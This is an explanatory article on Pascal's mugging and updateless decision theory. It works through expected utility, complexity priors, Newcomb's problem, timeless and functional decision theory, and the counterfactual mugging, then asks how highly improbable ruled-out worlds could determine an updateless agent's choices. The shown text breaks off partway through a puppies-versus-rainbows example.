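# Pascal-style reasoning about low-probability hypotheses in updateless decision theory

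## What is Pascal's mugging?

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Usually, a stranger makes an absurd promise or threat that the listener thinks is almost certainly false, but the stakes are so large that the tiny chance it is true outweighs everything else in an expected-value calculation. The name comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, brought the case into academic philosophy.

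Most discussions of Pascal's mugging assume an agent that revises its beliefs as evidence comes in and then acts on them. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed, instead follows whichever policy (a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation) scores best over all the worlds it thought possible at the start, including worlds that its evidence has since ruled out. Critics extend the ordinary problem to UDT, objecting that a very improbable world with large enough stakes could determine what the agent does, and might continue to do so whatever evidence the agent sees.

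### Expected utility, priors and updating

A *utility* is a number representing how much an agent values an outcome. An action's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the standard approach to decision theory, as Hájek and Jackson call it in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

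Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of fair coins and two-headed coins. Someone draws a coin, tosses it once where the agent can see, and offers a bet on the second toss in which the agent wins $10 on tails and loses $3 on heads. The agent values every dollar equally. Before the first toss, the agent can list three possible worlds, and the probabilities it gives them then are its *prior*.

| World | Prior | After seeing heads | Expected value of the bet |
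|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, first toss heads | 1/4 | 1/3 | +$3.50 |
| Fair coin, first toss tails | 1/4 | 0 | +$3.50 |
| Two-headed coin | 1/2 | 2/3 | −$3.00 |

Under the prior, the bet is worth (1/2 × 3.50) − (1/2 × 3), an expected gain of 25 cents. Then the first toss lands heads. *Updating* means ruling out the world that this observation contradicts and rescaling the probabilities of the remaining worlds so that they sum to one. The bet is now worth (1/3 × 3.50) − (2/3 × 3), an expected loss of about 83 cents, so the agent should decline. An *updateful* agent updates on its observations before comparing actions.

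### From Pascal's Wager to a finite offer

Blaise Pascal applied an early form of this reasoning to religion in his *Pensées*. If God's existence has any positive probability p, however small, and God would reward believers with infinite happiness, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the expected utility of wagering for God is ∞ × p plus some finite amount, which is infinite. That of wagering against God is finite, so one should wager for God.

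The infinite utility in Pascal's Wager causes a problem beyond the old objection that rival gods might reward opposite choices. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has infinite expected utility, since half of infinity is infinity. So does someone who ignores the argument and goes out for a hamburger, provided there is some chance of ending up a believer anyway. Every action then has the same expected utility. Hájek and Jackson add that the classical formulations of expected utility theory exclude infinite utilities. A critic of the Wager can therefore accept expected utility theory and object to the infinite utility.

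That reply does not work against Bostrom's dialogue. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to bring back double tomorrow if Pascal hands over his wallet, which contains 10 livres. Pascal refuses. He also refuses an offer of 2,000 times the contents, because he thinks a stranger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can grant any finite amount of happy life. Pascal values each happy day as much as the last, with no upper limit. He puts the chance that the man has such powers and will keep whatever promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days in exchange for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The offer has an expected value of 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 happy days, so Pascal gives up the wallet.

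The argument depends heavily on Pascal committing himself to a probability for *any* promise before the mugger names the amount. The philosopher Peter Baumann replied that Pascal's confidence should fall as the promise grows. Pascal does treat the offers of money this way, but *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the magic is different because one mechanism would supply any amount, so Pascal should estimate the probability that the mechanism exists.

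*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) extends the exchange with a Pascal who assigns lower probabilities to larger promises. He gives a promise of x days of bliss a probability of 1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)), so no single promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day. The mugger answers that if he promises x days, 2^x colleagues will silently promise the same. Pascal has to sum over all the promises that might come, and with the colleagues included the sum grows without limit, even after he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the colleagues are so implausible. He can avoid this with a steeper function, one that falls exponentially in x. But his only reason for choosing it is that it lets him keep his wallet, and the mugger can always describe a more generous arrangement.

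### Why payoffs outgrow probabilities

Pascal could avoid the charge of improvising if he had a general rule, fixed in advance, for how much to believe any claim. The best-known candidate is the *complexity prior*, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. The standard example, Solomonoff's prior, treats hypotheses as computer programs and gives a program of n bits the weight 2^-n. As Hutter puts it in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, the probability of some data is then roughly 2^-K, where K is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Favoring short programs is a mathematical form of Occam's razor. Updating works as it did with the coins, in that programs whose output conflicts with the observations are discarded. Nobody can run the procedure exactly, since it sums over infinitely many programs, as *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with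 LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) notes. Still, many people take it as the ideal that practical reasoning approximates.

Yudkowsky built his mugger to break this rule. The man asks for $5 and threatens, if he does not get it, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The number is in Knuth's up-arrow notation, in which each additional arrow stands for repeating the previous operation:

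- 3^3 is ordinary exponentiation, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3^^3 is 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it.
- 3^^^^3 repeats the triple-arrow operation in the same way, and no comparison with physical quantities gives any idea of its size.

A hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits to specify has a weight of 2^-1000, or about 10^-301, far less than the one in 10 quadrillion that Bostrom's Pascal allowed. To offset that weight, the payoff has to exceed 10^301. A tower of only four threes is far larger than that, with about 3.6 trillion digits, and 3^^^3 is a tower of more than seven trillion threes. Yudkowsky grants that "magic powers from outside the Matrix" is more complicated than its English wording suggests, because a program would have to specify a simulated world, an operator outside it and a channel between the two.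 Even if that took a million bits, the weight would be about 10^-301,030, and a payoff the size of the tower of four threes would still more than offset it.

The threat can also be made much bigger with only a slightly longer description. If one more arrow adds ten bits, the weight falls by a factor of 1,024 while the number of people goes from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3. The complexity prior penalizes the length of a description, and short descriptions can specify enormous numbers. Yudkowsky considered penalizing running time and memory as well, which would make a simulation of 3^^^^3 people very improbable. He called this a hack because, although it solves the problem, an agent that believed it would have reason to think the galaxies were tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which takes less computation than real galaxies.

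The size of the payoff does not quite settle the matter, because the victims might die whether or not the agent pays. Write q for the probability that the killing happens if the agent refuses, and r for the probability that it happens if the agent pays. Paying has the higher expected utility when

(q − r) × (disvalue of 3^^^^3 deaths) > (value of $5).

With a number that large on the left, almost any positive difference between q and r is enough. In Yudkowsky's words, the decision is "overwhelmingly dominated by whatever tiny differentials existed" in the probabilities. One can hope that the differences cancel exactly, bound the agent's utility function, or follow the economist Robin Hanson in penalizing hypotheses on which one person determines what happens to so many others. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory answer when he wrote, but he said that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality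 than hand over the $5.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, generalized the worry. He proved that with a prior of this kind and a computable utility function that has no upper or lower limit, the sums that define expected utility fail to converge, so the agent has no well-defined expected utilities to compare.

### The version without a mugger

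Pascal's mugging can arise without a mugger. In a comment on Pentashagon's *Strongmanning Pascal's Mugging* (2013), a LessWrong user called Kindly described what they thought was the scariest form of the problem. The hypothesis that sending Kindly $5 will spare 3^^^3 people from torture has some positive probability even before anyone asserts it. Hájek and Jackson make the same point with a random person in a stadium who, for all one knows, might repay the gift of one's wallet with fantastic amounts of happiness. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined that typing "QWERTYUIOP" could cause near-infinite suffering somewhere, though he took the example to show that such possibilities cancel out.

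Yudkowsky replied to Kindly that this was "the real core" of the problem. He said it arises when an agent values each additional person (or paperclip) as much as the last and weights explanations of its experience by simplicity. For such an agent, every decision, from giving to charity to crossing the street, depends on small differences in the probability of extremely unlikely hypotheses.

Game-theoretic solutions based on deterrence fail in this version because, as Paul Crowley remarked in the same thread, there is no mugger to deter. With a real mugger, an agent might adopt a reputation for never paying, since paying one mugger will attract more, much as governments refuse to negotiate with kidnappers. Giving the hypotheses a probability of exactly zero would work, but the agent could then never come to believe in the powers, whatever the mugger demonstrated, because updating only rescales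 the weights of the worlds that remain.

### Ordinary small chances

Small probabilities can still be worth acting on. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), Gregory Lewis collects cases in which people sensibly act on chances of one in a million or less. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and these failures hardly ever cause a fatal crash, yet pilots rehearse engine failure throughout their careers. People insure against remote losses. Astronomers track asteroids although the probability of a planet-killing impact is perhaps one in a million to one in ten million per century. On the estimates Lewis cites, a voter in an election with more than ten million voters has less than a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote, but the result affects everyone in the country, so the expected benefit can be a good reason to vote.

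Lewis treats a probability of one in a million as clearly ordinary and 10^-10 as "reasonably pascalian", but doesn't claim to know where the line falls. He points out that a numerical line has a problem, because one can divide a sensible precaution into pieces that each fall below it. For example, looking both ways before crossing a road averts perhaps eight serious injuries per million crossings, which adds up over a lifetime.

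Richard Chappell, commenting on Lewis's post, proposed a better test, which is whether good evidence supports the probability. Electoral models and asteroid surveys support their small probabilities, and if the number of voters grew a thousandfold, the case for voting would be about as good as before. The mugger's 10^-16 is nearly made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The test seems to capture the difference between the cases, but it does not tell an expected-utility maximizer what to do about the mugger, because a badly supported probability still goes into the sum unless something in the theory excludes it.

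Discarding the smallest probabilities also causes problems. Hájek and Jackson report an argument by Kosonen that agents who do so are vulnerable to a series of bets on which they are certain to lose money. Some philosophers conclude that we should accept *fanaticism*, the view that a guaranteed finite good is always worse than any positive probability, however small, of a large enough finite good. Wilkinson, for instance, thinks the consequences of fanaticism are easier to accept than those of rejecting it.

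### Choosing a plan in advance

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Russell (2022) asks what happens if the agent decides before meeting the mugger. A friend warns Pascal that a gang of muggers preys on people with unbounded utility functions and urges him to plan for the next encounter. Pascal agrees to bind himself to whatever plan looks best by his present probabilities. For each way that a mugger might appear, he multiplies the present probability p that a mugger of that appearance is honest by the u happy days on offer, and finds that accepting is better whenever p × u exceeds the one day that his wallet is worth. This is the same calculation he would have made on meeting the mugger, and he says, "But this changes nothing." Allowing for his own errors in estimating tiny probabilities changes which offers he should accept, but there is always some offer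 large enough that he should accept it.

The same is true of the coin bet. Under the prior, a policy of betting after heads has an expected loss of 3/4 × 83 cents, or about 63 cents, so the agent declines whether it plans ahead or updates first. The two methods agree here because what the agent does after one observation doesn't affect its payoff in worlds where it observes something else, but they can disagree when it does.

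Suppose the mugger promises to perform his magic tomorrow, and the day passes without any magic. A Pascal who updates on this rules out the worlds in which the mugger keeps his promise, so they no longer affect his choices. An agent that still judges policies by its prior keeps those worlds in its expected utility calculation at their original weight, and they can affect its choice now if its policy affects what happens in them. What happens to Pascal's mugging when an agent uses its prior to choose a policy, instead of using its updated beliefs to choose an action?

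## How do timeless and updateless decision theory compare actions?

To compare two actions, an agent has to imagine how things would go under each, which means judging what would change with the action and what would stay the same. This is usually easy, as with tomorrow's weather, which is the same whether or not someone packs an umbrella. Timeless and updateless decision theory grew out of cases where it is hard because somebody has predicted what the agent will do and already acted on the prediction.

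### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in 1969. A reliable predictor, whom later writers often call Omega, offers an agent two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. Omega has since left, so the contents cannot change. Should the agent take both boxes or only box B?

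*Evidential decision theory* ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega is right 99% of the time and dollars measure utility. Someone who learned they had taken only box B would expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Someone who learned they had taken both would expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes only box B.

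*Causal decision theory* ranks actions by what they cause. The agent's choice cannot affect whether the million is already in box B. If p is the probability that it is there, taking box B alone is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. The second figure is higher whatever p is, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. Omega will usually have predicted this, so the causal decision theorist usually leaves with $1,000. The two theorists want the same thing and both maximize expected utility. They disagree only about how likely it is that box B would be full if the agent took it alone.

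Evidential decision theory has trouble with a different problem. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes a gene that makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, although gum itself protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers die. Chewing gum suggests that one has the gene, so an evidential decision theorist seems bound to avoid it. A causal decision theorist chews, which looks right.

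Some philosophers think the two problems have the same structure, so that anyone who chews the gum should also take both boxes. Yudkowsky replies by asking what a causal decision theorist would commit to in advance. Before Omega makes its prediction, she would bind herself to take only box B, since that would cause Omega to fill it, but she would have no reason to bind herself to avoid gum, because that would not change her genes.

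### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky designed *timeless decision theory* (TDT) so that an agent would take one box and chew the gum. He treats a decision as the output of a computation, which can run in more than one place. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither display affects the other, but if both calculators work properly, both show 7336. It would make little sense to imagine one correctly showing a different sum while the other stayed the same. Omega predicts the agent's choice by modeling how the agent reasons, so the prediction and the choice are related in the same way.

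The agent compares its options in four steps:

1. It draws a causal graph of its situation, with a node for each thing that matters (the prediction, the contents of box B, its own action, the payoff) and arrows showing what influences what.
2. It adds a node for the output of its own decision computation. Arrows run from this node to every place where the computation occurs, which here means the agent's action and Omega's model of the agent.
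3. For each possible output, it sets the node to that output and recalculates everything downstream, leaving the rest of the graph alone.
4. It works out the expected utility of each resulting picture and returns the output that scored best.

A causal decision theorist also sets a node and recalculates what follows from it, but her node is the physical act of picking up boxes, which has no arrow to the prediction. When a TDT agent sets its node to "only box B", Omega's prediction changes too, and the expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 when it sets the node to "both". These figures match the evidential ones, but the agent reaches them differently, which affects its choice in the gum problem. The gene doesn't run the agent's decision computation, so no arrow leads from the new node to the gene, and the agent chews.

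Yudkowsky adds a variable for whether Omega's reasoning matches the agent's choice, which allows for a predictor that only probably matches and does not run an exact copy of the agent. If Omega is right with probability a, taking box B alone is worth $1,000,000 × a and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − a) + $1,000. With these payoffs, even a weak match is enough to favor taking one box, which is better whenever a is above 0.5005.

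The same method applies when different people reason alike. Suppose an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each must cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. An agent who sets the output of the shared computation can only make both cooperate or make both defect, so she cooperates. The twins' choices are *correlated decisions*, meaning that they match because the same reasoning produces them.

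TDT in its original form still updates on observations. *New paper* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked on the theory, says that TDT "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem where box B is transparent too. Omega fills box B if it predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that sees the million and updates on it is certain to get the million whether or not it also takes the $1,000, so it calculates that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Omega can predict this choice, so such agents almost always find box B empty.

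### Dai's world-programs

Dai proposed his own theory before Yudkowsky had published TDT in full. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes the agent as a program, S. S takes an input X, a string of bits containing all the agent's memories and sensory data, and outputs a decision, Y. Dai also treats the universe as a program, which calls S as a subroutine wherever the agent makes a decision.

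If S returned Y on input X instead of another output, every program that calls S with that input would receive Y and might then run differently. The same is true of programs that never call S but call a subroutine whose output always matches that of S. Dai calls all these effects the *logical consequences* of the choice. They include the effects on a predictor that models S accurately, which updateless decision theory can account for without a graph.

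Since the agent does not know which program its universe is, Dai gives S three things to work with. It has a list of world-programs. It has a utility function over their *execution histories*, the complete records of what happens when the programs run. And it has what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a routine that estimates how likely each combination of histories would be if S returned a given output on its current input. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of returning Y on input X as

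EU(Y, given X) = sum over E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where E is one combination of histories, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to it. The agent returns the output with the highest total.

If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, its utility function splits into a weight for each program and a utility for each way that program might run. The weights serve as the prior, although Dai describes the programs as ones the agent cares about, and some writers interpret the weights as how much the agent cares about each program.

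The agent, S, never updates in the usual way. Dai notes that when S receives an input, it may find that some programs never call it with that input and don't otherwise depend on its output. Those programs run the same way whatever S decides, so S can leave them out of the comparison without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the others. But a program that conflicts with S's observations stays in the calculation at its original weight if it still depends on S's output, for instance because a predictor in that program is modeling S.

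### Choosing a whole policy

Dai's 2009 version chooses one output at a time, for the input the agent has received. This can fail when the best output for one input depends on the output for another, as in an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ.

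The agent should say $20 both times. But suppose the coin lands heads and the agent believes, with probability q, that it would have said $10 on tails. Saying $10 is worth $10 × q and saying $20 is worth $20 × (1 − q), so the agent says $10 if q is above 2/3. On tails it can reason the same way about heads. If it says $10 both times, each answer is the best reply to the other, but the agent gets $10 instead of $20.

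Dai's correction, which he called UDT 1.1, is to choose the whole policy at once. The original version then became UDT 1.0. A commenter on *UDT1.01*, a later post about the theory's history, pointed out that the 2009 version lacks this step. The coin game has four policies. Saying $10 both times earns $10, saying $20 both times earns $20, and the two policies that give different answers earn nothing, so the agent chooses to say $20 both times.

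In McAllister's formal version, the agent works out the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at any input. It finds the best mapping once, and from then on it only looks up what that mapping prescribes for the input it has received. When the agent's preferences split into a weight and a utility for each world, the value of a policy is

V(policy) = sum over worlds of P(world) × U(world, policy).

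Here P(world) is the prior probability of a world, and U(world, policy) is the utility the agent expects in that world if it follows the policy. The agent's observation does not appear in the formula and determines only which action the chosen policy prescribes.

### Functional decision theory

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares presented *functional decision theory* (FDT), which MIRI describes as a successor to TDT and a generalization of UDT. FDT keeps TDT's method of setting a node for the output of a decision function and recalculating whatever depends on it, but its graph has a separate node for the function's output on each possible observation. When an FDT agent observes something, it switches to setting the node for that observation, without removing any worlds from its model.

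In the problem with two transparent boxes, an FDT agent that sees a full box B sets the node for "what I do on seeing it full". If it sets the node to leaving the $1,000, Omega fills box B 99% of the time, and the agent takes the $1,000 from box A when box B is empty, so the expected payoff is $990,010. If it sets the node to taking both boxes, Omega usually leaves box B empty, and the expected payoff is $11,000. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000 even though it can see the million.

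Yudkowsky and Soares formulate FDT to choose one action for one observation, as UDT 1.0 does, but they say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses whole policies. The main remaining difference from Dai's theory is how the agent works out the consequences of its choice. According to Soares, as quoted on LessWrong, Dai does not endorse FDT's graphs and hopes for a method closer to evidential decision theory, in which the agent conditions on its own output while uncertain about logic.

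Neither approach is complete. A computation's output is mathematically necessary, so an agent that imagines its own decision computation returning something else is usually imagining an impossibility. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows how this can go wrong when an agent evaluates policies by searching for formal proofs of their consequences. In one example, a program always outputs Low, in a setting where High, Med and Low earn 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that the program never outputs Med. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one can also prove that it would earn 3 if it did output Med, and the agent may conclude that Med is the best choice.

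The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such an impossible supposition. He asks why the agent could not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain action, an ordinary claim that might be true or false. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that how to calculate these probabilities is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Thought experiments about Omega avoid the problem by stipulating what depends on the agent's choice. Nobody has stipulated this for the strange and improbable worlds in Pascal's mugging, so an updateless agent would have to estimate it.

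### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes the case that most clearly separates updateless agents from the rest. Omega, which is completely honest, tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin and the coin came up tails, then asks for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. The agent knew nothing about the game until now, and it will never see Omega again.

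Dai turned this into a short world-program in which the agent starts with $100 (he swapped heads and tails, but nothing depends on that). Assuming that Omega predicts perfectly, the agent ends up with the following amounts:

| Policy | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse on tails | $100 | $100 | $100 |

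A UDT agent pays the $100 even if it never foresaw the game or promised to pay, because it compares the averages in the last column when Omega asks, and the heads world still has half the weight. Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor; Dai requires only that deciding to pay make the $10,000 sufficiently more likely. With a fair coin and these amounts, it has to raise the probability of receiving the $10,000 on heads by more than one percentage point, since one percent of $10,000 is the $100 at risk on tails.

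An updateful agent refuses. It has seen tails, so it gives the heads world a probability of zero and compares

- paying: 0 × $10,100 + 1 × $0 = $0
- refusing: 0 × $100 + 1 × $100 = $100.

Original TDT leads to the same result. A TDT agent understands that Omega runs the same decision computation, and that returning "pay" would change Omega's prediction. But the prediction only matters if the coin landed heads, and the agent has already ruled out those worlds, so it gives no weight to the benefit of paying.

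Causal and evidential decision theorists also refuse to pay after seeing tails, although both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. According to LessWrong, an evidential decision theorist will commit to paying at any time before she learns how the coin landed, while a causal decision theorist will commit only before Omega scans her to build its model. After the scan, the causal decision theorist believes she can no longer affect the model's behavior, so she refuses even before she sees the coin.

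LessWrong also mentions an exception in which an updateful agent may pay because it thinks it might be the agent in Omega's simulation. If it is, its answer decides whether the real agent receives $10,000. Suppose the agent cares about the real agent's money and gives probability s to being the simulation. Paying is then better if s × $10,000 exceeds (1 − s) × $100, which holds whenever s is above 1/101. The usual statement of the problem leaves this possibility out.

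The theories differ both in what the agent varies when it compares its options and in whether it updates beforehand:

| Theory | What the agent varies | Updates first? | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | The news that it acts a certain way | Yes | Takes only B | Refuses |
| Causal | Its physical act | Yes | Takes both | Refuses |
| TDT (original) | The output of its decision computation | Yes | Takes only B | Refuses |
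| UDT 1.1 | Its whole policy | No | Takes only B | Pays |
| FDT | The output of its decision function for what it observes | No | Takes only B | Pays |

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that chooses among policies can't do worse than one that updates, because "do whatever I would do if I updated" is one of the available policies. This is correct if policies are judged by their expected value under the prior. But someone who has just seen the coin land tails may reasonably ask why they should still judge by the prior, and Nesov himself wrote that paying begins to look like a bad idea at that point.

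### When updating makes no difference

The counterfactual mugging is an unusual case. Soares and Fallenstein remark that conditioning on one's observations is usually the best policy anyway, and the conditions under which it is best can be stated exactly.

Suppose that in each world w the agent makes one observation, o(w), and then acts once. Suppose also that what happens in w depends only on what the agent does in w, and not on what it would have done after some other observation. Write π(o) for the action that a policy π prescribes after observation o, and u(w, a) for the utility of world w if the agent does a there. The value of the policy is then

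V(π) = sum over w of P(w) × u(w, π(o(w))).

Now sort the worlds into groups, so that the agent makes the same observation in every world of a group. The group for observation o contributes

sum over w in the group of P(w) × u(w, π(o)),

and V(π) is the total of these contributions. Each contribution involves only one of the policy's prescriptions, the one for that group's observation. The agent can therefore find the best policy by taking the observations one at a time and choosing, for each, the action that makes its group's contribution as large as possible.

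An updateful agent that observes o gives each world in the group the probability P(w) / P(o), where P(o) is the total prior probability of the group, and gives every other world probability zero. The expected utility it calculates for an action is therefore the group's contribution divided by P(o). Dividing every action's value by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best. So, for any observation with positive prior probability, the best policy prescribes the same action an updateful agent would choose, or one that ties with it.

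This is why the agent offered the bet on the two-headed coins declined it whether it planned ahead or updated first.

The argument extends to an agent that acts several times in each world, if it remembers everything it has seen and done. The last action it takes after a particular history can only matter in worlds where that history occurs, so the agent should choose that action using the updated probabilities. Once the last decisions are settled, the same reasoning applies to the ones before them, and so on back to the first.

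The result can hold even when there is a predictor. In the original version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the same thing whether or not box B is full. Omega's prediction depends only on what the agent does after seeing that, so the value of the group still depends on a single prescription. An updateful agent can get the million if it traces the consequences of its choice as a TDT agent does. (Yudkowsky and Soares show that evidential, causal and functional decision theory also agree when the agent's action is correlated only with what it causes.) In the counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the payoff on heads depends on what the policy prescribes for tails, so the agent can't choose the prescriptions for the two groups separately.

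The result also covers Pascal's decision after the mugger has promised him magic within a day and the day has passed without any. The worlds in which the mugger keeps his word belong to a different group, because Pascal sees magic in them. If nothing in those worlds depends on what he would do after seeing no magic, they add the same amount to the value of every option. An updateless Pascal still counts them at their original weight, but they don't affect his choice, however many happy days they contain.

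Dai gives a longer example to show that his theory reproduces ordinary learning from evidence. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. The agent draws them one by one without putting them back, and before each draw it states a probability p that the next ball will be red. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of p if the ball is red and of 1 − p if the ball is white, so the best possible score is zero and confident mistakes score far below that. Each of the 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders of the balls is a possible world, and all are equally likely. The agent's input is the list of colors drawn so far.

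Consider what it should say after one red ball. Half of the orders, 1,814,400 of them, begin with red. The second ball is red in 806,400 of those and white in the other 1,008,000. The agent's answer to the input "red" therefore adds

806,400 × log p + 1,008,000 × log(1 − p)

to its total score over all the orders. This is largest when p is 806,400 / 1,814,400 = 4/9, which is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. The orders that begin with white are still on the agent's list at full weight. But the agent never receives the input "red" in them, so its answer to that input has no effect on their scores.

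In Dai's sample run, the balls came out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The agent's predicted probabilities of red, to two decimal places, were 0.50, 0.44, 0.38, 0.43, 0.50, 0.40, 0.25 and then zero three times, as if it had updated after each draw. Its final score was −7.98. It would have scored the same with any other order, because there are 252 equally likely sequences of five reds and five whites, and the base-2 logarithm of 1/252 is −7.98.

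Suppose the scoring changes so that whenever the first ball is white, the agent gets a bonus if it *would have* answered 0.9 after a red one. Answering 0.9 instead of 4/9 after red lowers its score by about 0.92 points on average in the orders that begin with red. Equally many orders begin with white, so any bonus above about 0.92 points makes 0.9 the better policy. A UDT agent that has just drawn a red ball will then answer 0.9, although it knows that the next ball is red in only four cases out of nine and that it cannot receive the bonus.

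## When does an improbable world decide what an updateless agent does?

In the urn game with a bonus, the agent's answer after drawing red depended on worlds in which the first ball was white. Those worlds had half the prior weight, so a modest bonus was enough to change the answer. Critics of UDT worry about worlds that have almost no weight but offer an enormous bonus.

In the LessWrong post *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Abram Demski points out that the usual claim that UDT pays in the counterfactual mugging assumes nothing else in the agent's prior bears on the decision. An agent that has to learn what kind of world it lives in needs a broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, which gives some weight to many strange worlds. Some of those worlds might reward the agent for what it would do in this one. Demski imagines, for example, a world of lizards that reward agents for updating. He concludes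 that the "weird stuff in its prior" will probably stop the agent from learning. After a commenter suggested that such worlds might offset one another, Demski weakened his claim. He wrote that unless someone designs the prior to prevent it, there will probably be many situations in which worlds the agent isn't in influence its actions more than what it knows about its own world.

Another post, *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, raises the same difficulty by asking how the agent knows that Omega is honest. The agent only learns this when it meets Omega. If it updates on the meeting, it needs a reason not to update on the coin as well. If it doesn't, its decision depends on which policy was best under its original prior, from before it knew anything about Omega or the world. The post expresses doubt that anyone knows enough to say what that policy would be. One commenter replied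 that a thought experiment exists to test a particular feature of a theory, so if remote possibilities interfere, one should change the thought experiment. This is a fair defense of the counterfactual mugging as a test, but an agent using UDT in an ordinary situation can't exclude the other possibilities by stipulation.

### How large the reward has to be

Neither post gives a threshold for how large a reward in a ruled-out world would have to be, but one follows from the formula for a policy's value. Suppose an agent has observed o and is considering an act that would leave it worse off by c, on average, than what an updateful agent would do. Now take two policies that differ only in what they prescribe after o, where the first prescribes this act and the second prescribes the updateful agent's choice.

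Now split the possible worlds into those in which the agent observes o, whose prior weights add up to p, and those in which it observes something else. In the worlds where it observes o, the costly act lowers the policy's value by p × c. In the other worlds the agent never performs the act, so most of them turn out the same under both policies. But suppose that in one of them, with prior weight q, somebody predicts what the agent would do after o and rewards it if it would perform the costly act. If the reward is worth G, then

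V(costly policy) − V(ordinary policy) = qG − pc.

A UDT agent therefore performs the act when qG > pc, or equivalently when G > (p/q) × c.

In the counterfactual mugging, p and q are both one half and c is $100, so any reward above $100 justifies paying. Omega offers $10,000. If the predictor in the ruled-out world is unreliable, G is the reward multiplied by how much the act raises the chance of getting it. If the act changes the outcome in several ruled-out worlds, the agent adds their contributions, counting punishments as negative.

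An updateful agent compares 0 × G with c and refuses, whatever G is. For a UDT agent, q never changes, so some finite reward is always large enough to make it accept. With a complexity prior and no upper limit on utility, such rewards are as easy to find as in the original Pascal's mugging. If a ruled-out world responds to what the agent would do after o, and its reward exceeds the threshold, no amount of further evidence against that world will change the agent's decision.

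A defender of UDT might accept all of this and reply that UDT departs from the best way of acting on the agent's own evidence only for a good reason, a larger gain elsewhere. Demski considers this objection and answers that a reason that comes from the prior is good only if the prior is good. In thought experiments, we assume that the prior describes the situation correctly, but an agent that starts with a broad prior has no such guarantee.

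### Ruled-out worlds without a predictor

The agent's action can also matter to a ruled-out world because of what the agent values there, even if nobody in that world predicts or rewards anything. In the comments on his post, Demski describes an agent that doesn't know whether puppies or rainbows are worth having. It gives each possibility a prior weight of one half and will learn the truth before it acts. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, while filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if puppies are what matters, because puppies are harder to make. Making the wrong one is worth nothing.

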